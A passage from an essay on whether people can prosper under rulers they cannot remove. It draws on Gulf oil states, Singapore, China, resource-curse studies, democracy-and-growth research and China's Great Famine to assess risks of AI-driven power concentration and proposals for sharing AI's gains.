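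Rebels were fighting him anyway. A Marxist movement was gaining ground in the south, and in 1970 a second group began attacks in the north. That July his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos told the British that his state's stability depended on developing it quickly. He also kept spending heavily on the army, which had defeated the southern rebels by 1976. Of every 1,000 children born in Oman, 159 died young in 1971 and 9 in 2010.

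Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. The president's small circle kept most of it, and the child mortality rate in 2010 was still 109 per 1,000.

Eibl and Hertog tested their explanation on countries around the world. For each oil state that faced an organised movement to overthrow the central government, they used the records of countries that had faced no such threat to estimate how it would have developed without one. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment in the threatened states was 15 percentage points higher than the estimate, though the results for primary schools were mixed. They found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, whose governments struggle to pay for both soldiers and schools. They also found none where rebels wanted to break away, since better schools don't satisfy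 people who want their own state.

This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of nineteenth-century Europe, except that the Gulf rulers could afford to keep paying and so never had to offer the vote. They still respond to threats by spending money. In early 2011, as protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, pay and benefits. The package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

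The benefits are for citizens, but nearly nine in ten people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, as are about four in ten in Saudi Arabia. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Traditionally, workers needed that employer's permission to change jobs and, in some countries, to leave the country. Governments have relaxed these rules, but *World Report 2026: Saudi Arabia* still describes widespread wage theft and gruesome deaths at work.

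Most migrants go because they can earn several times what they would at home, and the money they send back has helped millions of families in South Asia and the Philippines. They gain from the oil too, but less than they would if they could bargain freely. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates began letting workers whose contracts had ended move to another employer without the old one's consent. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that this raised those workers' pay by about a tenth.

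The Gulf fits poorly with the idea that people have leverage because the economy needs their work. Its economies could hardly run without migrants, but an employer can send home a migrant who complains and hire another. Citizens do much less of the necessary work and live much better, partly because rulers have to worry about what citizens might do politically.

Citizens can also lose their citizenship. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended parliament, which had been the most powerful in the Gulf. His government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. Like the slave with the kindly master, they had until then lived comfortably under a ruler who left them alone.

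### Singapore

Singapore had no oil, and at independence in 1965 its output was about $500 per person at the prices of the time. Life expectancy was about 65 years. The government built public housing for most of the population, expanded schools and attracted foreign manufacturers. About nine in ten resident households now own their homes.

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959. Officials count the votes honestly, but the party has made it hard for anyone else to win. In 1963 the authorities detained more than a hundred left-wing politicians and trade unionists without trial, including leaders of the main opposition party. The government held one opposition politician, Chia Thye Poh, for nearly 23 years without trial. Later, party leaders sued opponents for defamation, sometimes bankrupting them. Before the 1997 election the prime minister told voters that districts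 choosing the opposition would get housing improvements last.

Lee Kuan Yew, who was prime minister until 1990, openly defended limits on political competition. In a 1992 speech in Manila he said that developing countries need "discipline more than democracy", and that the final test of a political system is whether it improves living standards for most people. This is close to premise 3, although he added that a good system should also allow as much personal freedom as is compatible with others' freedom. He worried that elections reward politicians for unaffordable promises and can divide a country with several ethnic groups. In 1994 he suggested giving men over 40 with families two votes each because, he reasoned, they would think about their children's future.

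Lee's argument deserves to be taken seriously because he delivered what he promised, which few rulers with his views have done. Singapore was also unusually free of corruption. But we can't conclude from his success that jailing opponents was necessary. We would need to know how Singapore would have done under the same economic policies with a freer opposition, and we can't learn that from the record of one small port city.

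Singapore's rulers also had strong reasons to invest in people. They had no other source of income, and in the early years they were competing with a popular left. Voters always kept some leverage. In 2011 the governing party won 60 percent of the vote, its worst result since independence. It still held nearly all the seats, but it cut ministers' pay by about a third, built more flats and slowed immigration. A ruling party that could ignore its voters would have had less reason to do any of this.

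Lee didn't think he needed people's agreement to interfere in their private lives. In 1987 he said that the government decided what was right, "never mind what the people think", and gave the choice of neighbours as an example. Two years later the government introduced ethnic quotas for blocks of public housing. It wanted to prevent segregation, and the quotas may well have done so. But they also show that a government can decide where people live even when those people are well off.

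The people left out were mostly the party's opponents and low-paid foreign workers. When Covid spread through the workers' crowded dormitories in April 2020, the government confined some 300,000 migrants there. More than a year later, many still could not go out freely, though most other residents could.

### China since 1978

China is the largest example of living standards rising under unelected rulers. The World Bank estimates that 88 percent of its people lived on less than $1.90 a day in 1981, at 2011 prices, and that fewer than 1 percent do now. Nearly 800 million people left extreme poverty. Health had improved earlier, with life expectancy already in the mid-sixties by 1978 despite the famine of 1959–61.

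The Communist Party had held power for almost three decades before this growth began, so a strong government alone can't explain it. The growth began when the party gave up some control. In late 1978, 18 farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their collective's land and agreed that each family would keep whatever it grew beyond the state's quota. They knew they could go to prison for it, and promised to raise one another's children if that happened. Local officials tolerated the experiment because harvests rose, and within a few years the party had extended similar arrangements to nearly the whole country.

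The party later allowed private companies and let hundreds of millions of people leave farming for the cities. It needed growth, partly to win back public support after Mao's rule, and it promoted many local officials who delivered it. Factories competed for workers. Although workers could not form independent unions, their pay rose quickly in the 2000s, when the supply of young people willing to leave the countryside began to run short. As after the Black Death, people without political rights gained because employers had to bid for their work.

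So the Chinese case supports premise 3 less than the fall in poverty suggests. Political power stayed concentrated, but the people who escaped poverty had gained a good deal of power over their own working lives. The Communist Party also needed their work throughout, just as Singapore's rulers needed the work of their own citizens.

The controls that remained affected nearly everybody. From about 1980 to 2015, the state told most couples how many children they could have, and officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. The household registration system still ties many public services to a person's official home, so rural migrants who have worked in a city for years may be unable to send their children to a state school there. In 2009 a court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for essays and a petition calling for democracy. He won the Nobel Peace Prize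 the next year and died in custody in 2017. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial from 2017, and they also use AI to monitor the region.

Money didn't protect people from this power. Jack Ma, one of the richest men in China, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Days later the government blocked his company Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the world's largest, and he disappeared from public view for months. In 2017 the Saudi crown prince locked up hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen in a luxury hotel in Riyadh until most agreed to hand over assets. Some may have been corrupt, but none got a public trial before settling.

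It is also hard to learn how content people in these countries are, because they have reasons to be careful about what they say. In the surveys by Adserà, Arenas and Boix, free elections mattered much less to people in Singapore and urban China than to Americans. This is some evidence that many people there accept prosperity without political power. But free elections would at least give those who don't accept it a way to say so.

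### Does oil keep rulers in power?

Norway found a giant oil field in 1969. By then it had been a democracy for more than half a century, with honest officials and a free press. Its parliament taxed the oil companies heavily and later put the proceeds in a fund that is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Governments are normally supposed to spend only about 3 percent of it each year. Norwegians can vote out the people who manage their oil, and they still pay high taxes on their wages.

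Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a government that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in 1970. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways such income could keep a ruler in power. A government that doesn't tax people gives them less reason to demand a say in how it spends money. It can also buy off discontent with jobs and benefits, stop independent groups from forming, and pay for a larger security force. A country that gets rich from oil may also not develop the kind of educated, specialised workforce that had the skills and bargaining power to demand democracy elsewhere.

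Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He predicted each country's score from its score, oil exports, income, religion and several other features five years earlier. Each percentage point of national output that came from fuel exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035. That adds up to about 1.5 points in a country like Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were around 45 percent of output. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and brings governments less easy money.

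The predicted damage was much greater in poor countries. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 per person would lose 0.93 points within five years if it began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. With an income of $8,000 per person, it would lose only 0.16 points, because the same exports would be a much smaller share of its economy.

Comparing countries in this way is seriously flawed because Saudi Arabia differs from Norway in much more than its oil. Researchers can avoid some of the problem by comparing each country with itself as its oil income changes. Ross did this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison central to a 2011 study that went back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or other resources to make countries less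 democratic. Of the 53 resource-dependent countries they examined one by one, they thought resources might have harmed only eight.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that researchers could learn very little from most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the companies' assets and began receiving the money. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had counted oil states as unharmed if they had become a little more democratic, although other countries had moved much further toward democracy.

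This reply is convincing on the timing and fits the theory well, since rulers can't rely on money that foreign companies are taking. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall repeated Haber and Menaldo's analysis with a method for handling missing data, and his results supported Andersen and Ross.

Another difficulty is that politics can affect how much oil a country finds and pumps. In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, Cassidy (2019) avoided this problem by using geology. Oil forms only in certain basins of sedimentary rock, and governments can't choose where those are. He estimated each country's expected oil production from its basins, and found that more oil led to less democracy, more corruption and lower tax revenue. It also raised output per person without significantly harming the rest of the economy. The loss of democracy was concentrated in countries whose rulers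 had faced few constraints between 1950 and 1965, which helps explain why Norway escaped it.

Geology isn't a perfect test, because suitable basins are more common in countries that had large Muslim populations in 1950. When Cassidy allowed for this, the estimated political harm shrank but didn't disappear. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect comes almost entirely from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Most oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the 1980s, and so have Mexico and Indonesia after long dictatorships. Smith and Waldner also think the very small Gulf states distort the statistics, because these states survived while most other tiny principalities became part of larger countries.

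The evidence supports a modest version of the theory. Since governments took control of oil, it has probably helped some already unaccountable rulers remain so, most clearly in the Gulf. It is much less clear that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. Ross himself, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), emphasizes that authoritarian governments last longer with oil.

### The intelligence curse

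*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the theory to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI would have little economic reason to invest in ordinary people. They expect most people to end up depending on charity, or worse.

They see AI as more dangerous than oil for two reasons. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop the rest of the economy, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials, whereas AI might do those jobs too.

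Drago and Laine's forecast begins from the claim that "resource-rich states today neglect their citizens". This is wrong as a general rule. They describe how much Oman improved, and they accept that some oil states have large welfare systems. Most statistical studies find that oil states have worse health and schooling than other countries, but as Eibl and Hertog point out, many of these studies compare oil states with countries that have the same income today. This makes Oman look bad beside countries that grew rich by educating their people. The fairer comparison is with what Oman would have been without oil. A few studies avoid this mistake, and they find that resources improved health and education.

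The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the main examples in *The Intelligence Curse*, is also a poor fit. The book contrasts the country's $24 trillion of untapped minerals with the poverty of its population, but minerals still in the ground bring in no money. Congo's government has very little revenue for a country of over 100 million people, and the country has suffered decades of war and, before that, decades of theft by the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko. Its rulers have certainly neglected people, but they had nothing like the income that Drago and Laine expect from AI.

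*Position*, a paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) proposing a tax on the use of AI models, goes further. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This was a reasonable description of Venezuela after its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but it's badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oman produces about $40,000 per person a year, and life expectancy there is about 80. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or roughly $1,100 a year. Some Saudis are poor, and a United Nations expert who visited in 2017 found neighbourhoods in very bad condition, but nobody has produced evidence that most Saudis or Omanis live near that line. The mistake doesn't affect the case for the tax, which rests mainly on the prospect that governments will lose revenue from taxing wages.

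The amount of money per person also matters a lot. The Saudi government received about $200 billion from oil in 2024, or roughly $10,000 per citizen. Nigeria's oil exports brought in less than $50 billion, or around $200 per person, so even a perfectly honest government could not have made Nigerians rich with that money. If AI produces as much wealth as Drago and Laine expect, an AI economy might look more like Qatar than Congo in this respect, because the AI's owners could keep everyone comfortable at a small cost to themselves.

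The example of the Gulf supports the claims about power in *The Intelligence Curse* much better than its claims about poverty. Gulf citizens are healthy and mostly well off, but after half a century of oil wealth they still can't remove their rulers. This is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay rich but lose their influence.

The lack of poverty is only limited comfort, though, because Eibl and Hertog found that rulers shared when they feared overthrow. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear. If they are right, the rulers of an AI state might have as much money as the Gulf monarchs but lack the monarchs' main reason for sharing it. They might still share out of kindness, religious duty or a wish to be loved. These motives do influence rulers, but Sultan Said had them too and still shared little.

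Norway offers better grounds for hope, and Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can prevent the curse. They suggest we will know it is taking hold when governments depend on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway, Saudi Arabia and Congo depend on resources. But Norway is on that list, so the source of a government's money is a poor warning sign on its own. It matters at least as much whether voters already control the government when the money arrives. Most leading AI companies are American, and the United States is a rich, old democracy, the kind of country where oil has done the least political damage.

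But Norway has always needed its people's work. Oil provides about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and most of the rest comes from what Norwegians earn and spend. Strikes can shut down the ports, and in July 2022 a strike began to cut gas supplies that much of Europe relied on, until the government ordered arbitration. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a large income from a resource without losing control of it, but no democracy has yet had to manage when most of its citizens had nothing to withhold except their votes.

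Oil states also have fewer people to satisfy than an AI economy would. Gulf rulers share oil income with their own citizens, but Yemenis next door have no claim on Saudi oil. Many Yemenis used to benefit from it by working in Saudi Arabia, which exempted them from needing a sponsor to live there. Saudi Arabia withdrew the exemption in 1990, after Yemen's government failed to support it against Iraq, and several hundred thousand people had to go home. If a few countries earn most of the income from AI, most of the world's people will live outside those countries.

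## How concentrated rule affects living standards

The Gulf monarchies, Singapore and China since 1978 show that people can get much richer under rulers they can't remove. But these are among the most favorable examples. Even someone who cares only about living standards should also count the countries where unaccountable rulers made people poorer or let them starve.

### Democracy and average growth

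*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Income per person averaged about $8,100 a year in the democracies and $2,100 elsewhere. As with the oil states, this gap is weak evidence of what democracy does to income, because the countries differ in so many other ways. Comparing the same country before and after it became democratic can also mislead, because dictatorships tend to fall during slumps and the economy might have recovered under any government.

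The researchers counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes away from it. Leaving out the labels for individual countries, their main equation is

*y*ₜ = β*D*ₜ + γ₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + γ₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + γ₃*y*ₜ₋₃ + γ₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + α + δₜ + εₜ

where *y* is the logarithm of income per person and *D* is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier years of income account for the slump. The term α covers lasting differences between countries, δ covers whatever affected all countries in a given year, and ε is everything else. They estimate that democracy at first raises income by 0.787 percent. The four γ terms add up to about 0.963, which means that most of each gain carries over into later years. In the long run the gains build up to 0.787/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent. Most of this arrives within 25 to 30 years, so it amounts to roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

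Two other methods gave similar answers. The researchers estimated a gain of 20 to 25 percent when they compared new democracies with dictatorships whose incomes had recently followed a similar path. They estimated about 25 percent when they used regional waves of democratisation, which are less likely to depend on a country's own economic prospects because they begin in neighbouring countries. They are less sure of the reasons for the gain, but new democracies seem to invest more, school more children and have less unrest.

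The 21 percent figure has a wide margin of error, from about 7 to 35 percent. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, Eberhardt argues that democracy may help some countries more than others, and that shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis hit countries unequally. When he allowed for both problems, he still found a lasting benefit, but only about half as large. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, he showed that the original results were sensitive to dropping a few chosen observations. Another re-analysis, *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), reproduced the 21 percent figure and got similar estimates of democracy's immediate effect with different methods.

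*The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review from Stanford's Democracy Action Lab, describes a survey of 188 studies which found that democracy had a positive effect on economic growth overall. The effect often became statistically insignificant once researchers controlled for education. But if democracies educate more children, controlling for education removes part of the benefit the researchers are trying to measure.

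The most serious challenge comes from a more recent paper, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025), which found that democracy has reduced growth in this century. Narita blames populist and protectionist governments for weakening trade and investment. He got the same result using satellite measurements of light at night, so false statistics from dictatorships can't explain it. Two decades is a short time over which to judge a political system, particularly when it includes a financial crisis that began in the United States. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that the 20 percent figure always holds.

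More cross-country studies may not settle the matter. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, counted more than 1,100 such studies of democracy's effects since 2000. Even if democracy had no effect on anything, about 55 of them would show a significant effect by chance at the usual 5% level. The studies also all have to draw on much the same changes of government.

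Democracy has probably helped growth somewhat over the past 60 years, though perhaps not lately. Apart from Narita's, these studies give little support to the idea that a country must accept unaccountable rulers to get rich.

### Checking growth figures from space

Most research on growth relies on figures that governments publish, and a ruler who controls the statistics office can exaggerate them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite images of night-time light. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and light measured by satellite is hard to fake. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported output in autocracies than in democracies.

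He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a government with true growth of 2 percent would report 2.7 percent. After 20 years, it would report that incomes had risen by 70 percent when they had risen by 49 percent.

The gap could also arise if industries in autocracies produce more output per unit of light, but it remained after Martinez accounted for many such differences between countries. It was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints on doing so, which differences in industry would not easily explain. The 35 percent is an average, and China's growth since 1978 would be extraordinary even if officials had overstated it by that much.

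If dictatorships exaggerate, comparisons based on official figures make democracy look worse than it is. A country that becomes democratic and starts reporting honestly will appear to fall behind neighbours that keep exaggerating. Acemoglu and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the benefit of democracy. False figures can also mislead rulers, if local officials inflate the numbers before they reach the capital.

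### When leaders die

Averages also hide how much growth varies between countries. Autocracies have produced both China's boom and Venezuela's collapse, as the Democracy Action Lab points out, while democracies are less likely to reach either extreme.

Economists can't easily tell how much of this is due to the leader, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they tested whether it changed by more than usual around these deaths.

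When an autocrat died, the variance of the change in economic growth was 62 percent above normal. There was no detectable effect when the leader of a democracy died. Based on these results, an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 2.1 percentage points to growth each year.

If a country grows at 2 percent a year under an average autocrat, it would grow at 4.1 percent under one who is a standard deviation better, and incomes would more than double in 20 years. Under one who is a standard deviation worse, incomes would be slightly lower after 20 years than at the start.

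Growth was about as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise. So the study shows that how people fare under an autocrat depends heavily on which one they get, not that autocrats are bad for growth. China's income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent afterwards. In Mozambique, income per person fell by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised land and saw most of the country's Portuguese settlers leave. It grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Machel wasn't to blame for all of the decline, because Rhodesia and then South Africa supported the rebels he was fighting.

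Only about 22 of the 57 leaders governed democracies, a sample small enough that the researchers could have missed a modest effect there. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, also points out that showing leaders matter in general says little about what any particular leader contributed. The 57 deaths therefore don't show how much of Singapore's growth was due to Lee Kuan Yew, who was not among the leaders studied.

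Jones and Olken also found that autocrats had a stronger effect if they governed without political parties or a legislature. More recent work fits this. The Democracy Action Lab reports that Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu (2025) separated autocracies in which one person holds power with few constraints from those in which institutions constrain the leader. Incomes under personal rule grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than in democracies, while incomes in the other autocracies grew as fast as in democracies. Growth in the constrained autocracies doesn't answer the worry that AI will put power in the hands of a few individuals, because that would be closer to personal rule.

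### China's Great Famine

The deadliest famine in history happened under a government that was trying to make China rich. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. By then the state controlled nearly all the food. It had merged farms into collectives, banned private grain stores and stopped villagers from moving away. After each harvest it took grain for the cities, export and reserves, and communal kitchens served the villagers what was left.

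In 1959, food production per person fell by about 15 percent, partly because of bad weather and partly because the campaign had moved workers from farms to industry. The government still took a larger share of the harvest than before, almost 30 percent at the peak. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in just over three years, nearly all of them in the countryside. The range is wide because researchers have to estimate how many deaths officials never recorded and how many of the dead would have died anyway.

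Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside had enough food overall. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, villagers had about 2,329 calories per person per day. They needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children, and an estimated 804 to stay alive. Based on official harvest figures, the government would have had to take 73 percent of the grain to leave villagers below the survival level, far more than it reported taking. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person.

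The proposed explanation is that the government fixed in advance how much grain each region had to hand over. In one example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons. The government expects a poor harvest one year in five and sets its demands so that all three get the same amount on average.

| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
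| Government takes or gives | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year the two regions grow 336 tons, enough to give everybody 112. But the government still takes 106 tons from region A, so the people who grew the most food go hungry. Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. The rest may have had other causes, such as the zeal of ambitious provincial officials.

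The government could have saved many lives by taking less grain when the harvest was poor. But it often needed more than a year to measure a harvest, so it based its demands on output from two or more years earlier. In 1957 it had purged many of its officials, which left fewer statisticians to measure harvests. Local leaders also sent false reports. Some hid grain to feed their villages or to sell, and others exaggerated the harvest to please their superiors. A fixed target at least meant that the central government didn't have to rely on these reports.

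In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned China's other leaders about the danger of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Many of them didn't believe production had fallen, or thought that if it had, the answer was to enforce the collective system more strictly. Mao had Peng dismissed, and that autumn the government took more grain than ever. It didn't begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred. By then Mao had also cut the meetings of the party's top committee from twice a week to six times a year.

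### Sen on famine and democracy

Amartya Sen thinks that newspapers and elections would have stopped China's famine. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) argues that disastrous policies continued for three years because the country had no opposition parties or free press to criticise them. Sen considers famines easy to prevent, because most victims are poor people who can no longer afford food, and a government can give them an income by employing them on public works. If an elected government fails to do so, journalists will report it and voters can remove the people responsible. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, and Sen says that famines disappeared after independence in 1947.

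Amartya Sen writes in *Development as Freedom*, as quoted in Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), that no functioning democracy, rich or poor, has ever had a famine. His article for the Journal of Democracy limits the claim to substantial famines in independent democracies with a relatively free press.

*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) uses the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar to challenge Sen's claim. Critics also cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. These crises were all far smaller than China's, which is an important difference. Sen's defenders can also say that these democracies weren't functioning properly, but they need evidence of that besides the famines themselves. Otherwise, no famine could count against his claim.

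Zimbabwe is an even more awkward case, because Sen includes it among the poor democracies that got through droughts in the early 1980s without a famine. In 1984 Robert Mugabe's government cut off food supplies to drought-stricken southern Matabeleland, where it was fighting dissidents. Mugabe had won free elections four years earlier, but most people in Matabeleland supported his rival. Kenya, by contrast, had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy, according to Crooked Timber. So elections don't guarantee protection from famine, and a country can sometimes avoid it without them.

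Sen's condition that the country be independent also matters. Britain had an elected parliament in 1943, when two to three million people died in the Bengal famine, but the people starving there could not vote for it.

### Democracies that fail and autocracies that learn

Elections also do less to reduce suffering that is ordinary and slow. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year in the mid-1980s if India had had China's death rate. By that estimate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in its famine. Children dying of diarrhoea every year don't make news the way a famine does, and Indian governments could win elections without doing much about these deaths.

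For someone who cares only about living standards, this is the best argument for China's system. But China owed much of its advantage to basic health care and schooling, which an elected government can also provide, as the Indian state of Kerala's did. Sen notes that Kerala had a higher literacy rate than any Chinese province and, without coercion, a lower birth rate than China as a whole.

Democracies also make sudden and terrible mistakes. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and the government took about as long to change course as Mao's did. But voters removed Herbert Hoover in 1932. They only needed to know that his policy had failed, not which policy would work. Nobody in China could remove Mao, who began another disaster, the Cultural Revolution, in 1966 and stayed in power until he died ten years later.

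The Chinese government learned something from the famine. It let villagers store and cook their own food again, began importing grain, and by 1965 had cut its share of the harvest to about 10 percent. China has had no famine since. The party had a strong reason to change because the villagers who had suffered most from the famine were its main supporters. It also organised campaigns to persuade them that bad weather and corrupt local officials were to blame for it.

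Concentrated rule probably helped China's famine continue, even if central planning caused it. About 80 percent of China's people worked in agriculture, and it's hard to believe that they would have voted to keep a system that took their food while they starved. More than 60 percent of the people who died of famine in the twentieth century lived in centrally planned economies, and few autocrats would now try to run every farm from the capital, so another famine like China's is less likely. But a different ruler could make an equally bad mistake about something else.

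Better information might prevent some of these mistakes. With satellites and AI, a government today could estimate a harvest within days instead of waiting more than a year. That would have helped with the out-of-date targets, but Mao heard Peng's warning and rejected it. Better surveillance might even have killed more people. Villagers stayed alive partly by illegally eating unripe crops from the fields, and in 1960 officials sometimes ignored black-market trade in food. A government able to enforce all its rules could have stopped both.

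There is only weak reason to expect slower growth on average when a few people hold power, but much better reason to expect larger mistakes that last longer. That should trouble even someone who would happily give up the vote for a higher income, because that income would depend on rulers whom nobody could replace if they governed badly. Sen adds that people may not notice the lack of protection while things are going well. Indonesians had enjoyed decades of growth under Suharto before the 1997 financial crisis, and those who lost their livelihoods in it had little way to make the government listen.

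This evidence comes from national governments. Customers can usually leave a badly run company more easily than citizens can leave a badly run country, but only if they have somewhere else to go. Other countries also gave people in China some protection against Mao's mistakes, because his successors could compare China with them. When Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, he could see how far China had fallen behind. If the same few people made the important decisions everywhere, their successors would have no differently run country to compare with their own.

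## Whether promised benefits would last and lost power could be regained

Suppose AI makes everybody rich, and its owners sincerely promise to share the gains. This is the best case for premise 3. People would still want to know who could make the owners or their heirs keep the promise, and whether anybody could take power back if they broke it.

### Plans for sharing the gains

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reviews the main proposals for an economy in which AI can do every kind of work better than people. A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum with no conditions. In trials, such payments have generally improved people's lives and hardly reduced how much they work, but no country has permanently introduced a universal basic income. Universal basic capital would give everyone a right to part of the income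 from capital, for example through a public fund that owned shares in AI companies. The other proposals are mainly ways to raise the money.

| Proposal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Simple, and reaches everyone | Falls behind a growing economy unless the amount rises automatically |
| Universal basic capital | Payments grow with the amount of capital | Fails if people can sell their holdings |
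| Tax on capital | Reaches the income that AI increases most | Owners can move capital abroad or hide profits |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Owners pay before they build, so evasion is harder | Officials must monitor closely what gets built |
| Tax on land or energy | Land can't move, and electricity is easy to meter | Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income |
| Tax on consumption | Doesn't discourage investment if the rate is constant | Misses whatever AI uses for purposes other than human consumption |

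Growiec and colleagues think that either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by taxing capital is most likely to reduce inequality permanently. They are least hopeful about taxing the use of AI models, which Irwin, Wu and Barez propose. In their model, production requires physical equipment as well as thinking. Once AI can do all the thinking cheaply, chips and robots become the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns them. A tax on AI use would therefore apply to a shrinking share of the economy.

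The review barely covers politics, noting only that owners might evade taxes, move their capital or lobby. It predicts that they would lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy. If the payment started at a quarter of average income and never rose, while average income grew by 7 percent a year, it would fall to about 6 percent of average income after 20 years without any vote to cut it.

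### Who could enforce the promise

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend because the state had a large budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that dividends need yearly approval like any other spending. Alaskans could at least punish the politicians responsible. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends.

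Shares might give people a stronger claim than a yearly payment, because courts protect property and AI's owners rely on the same courts to protect theirs. But governments can treat one kind of property differently from the rest. In 2008 Argentina's government, with congressional approval, took over the private pension savings of millions of workers and gave them state pension rights instead. Universal basic capital would be easy to single out because it would need special rules to stop people from selling their holdings. Without those rules many would sell, as most Russians sold their vouchers.

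Charity from AI's owners would depend on their kindness, but governments can enforce a tax by threatening to seize property. Voters in a democracy would then rely on officials, judges and soldiers to keep carrying out what voters decide. American generals could in principle have ignored the voters at any time in the past century, and none has tried. But they would have needed a great many people to cooperate, and AI could reduce that need.

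Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. One proposal in the review would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, so that they couldn't avoid contributing by moving. This works as long as the companies want to keep selling to customers there, which depends on those customers having an income to spend.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests sharing AI's benefits in a way that also gives people leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. For instance, governments could require that a share of all AI chips run only with permission from individual citizens, who would rent out that permission and could refuse to renew it. This is more promising than a payment alone, because people would again control something the economy needs. But they would depend on governments and chipmakers to keep these restrictions built into the chips,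 and an owner with enough unrestricted chips could ignore citizens' refusals.

### When repression is cheaper than sharing

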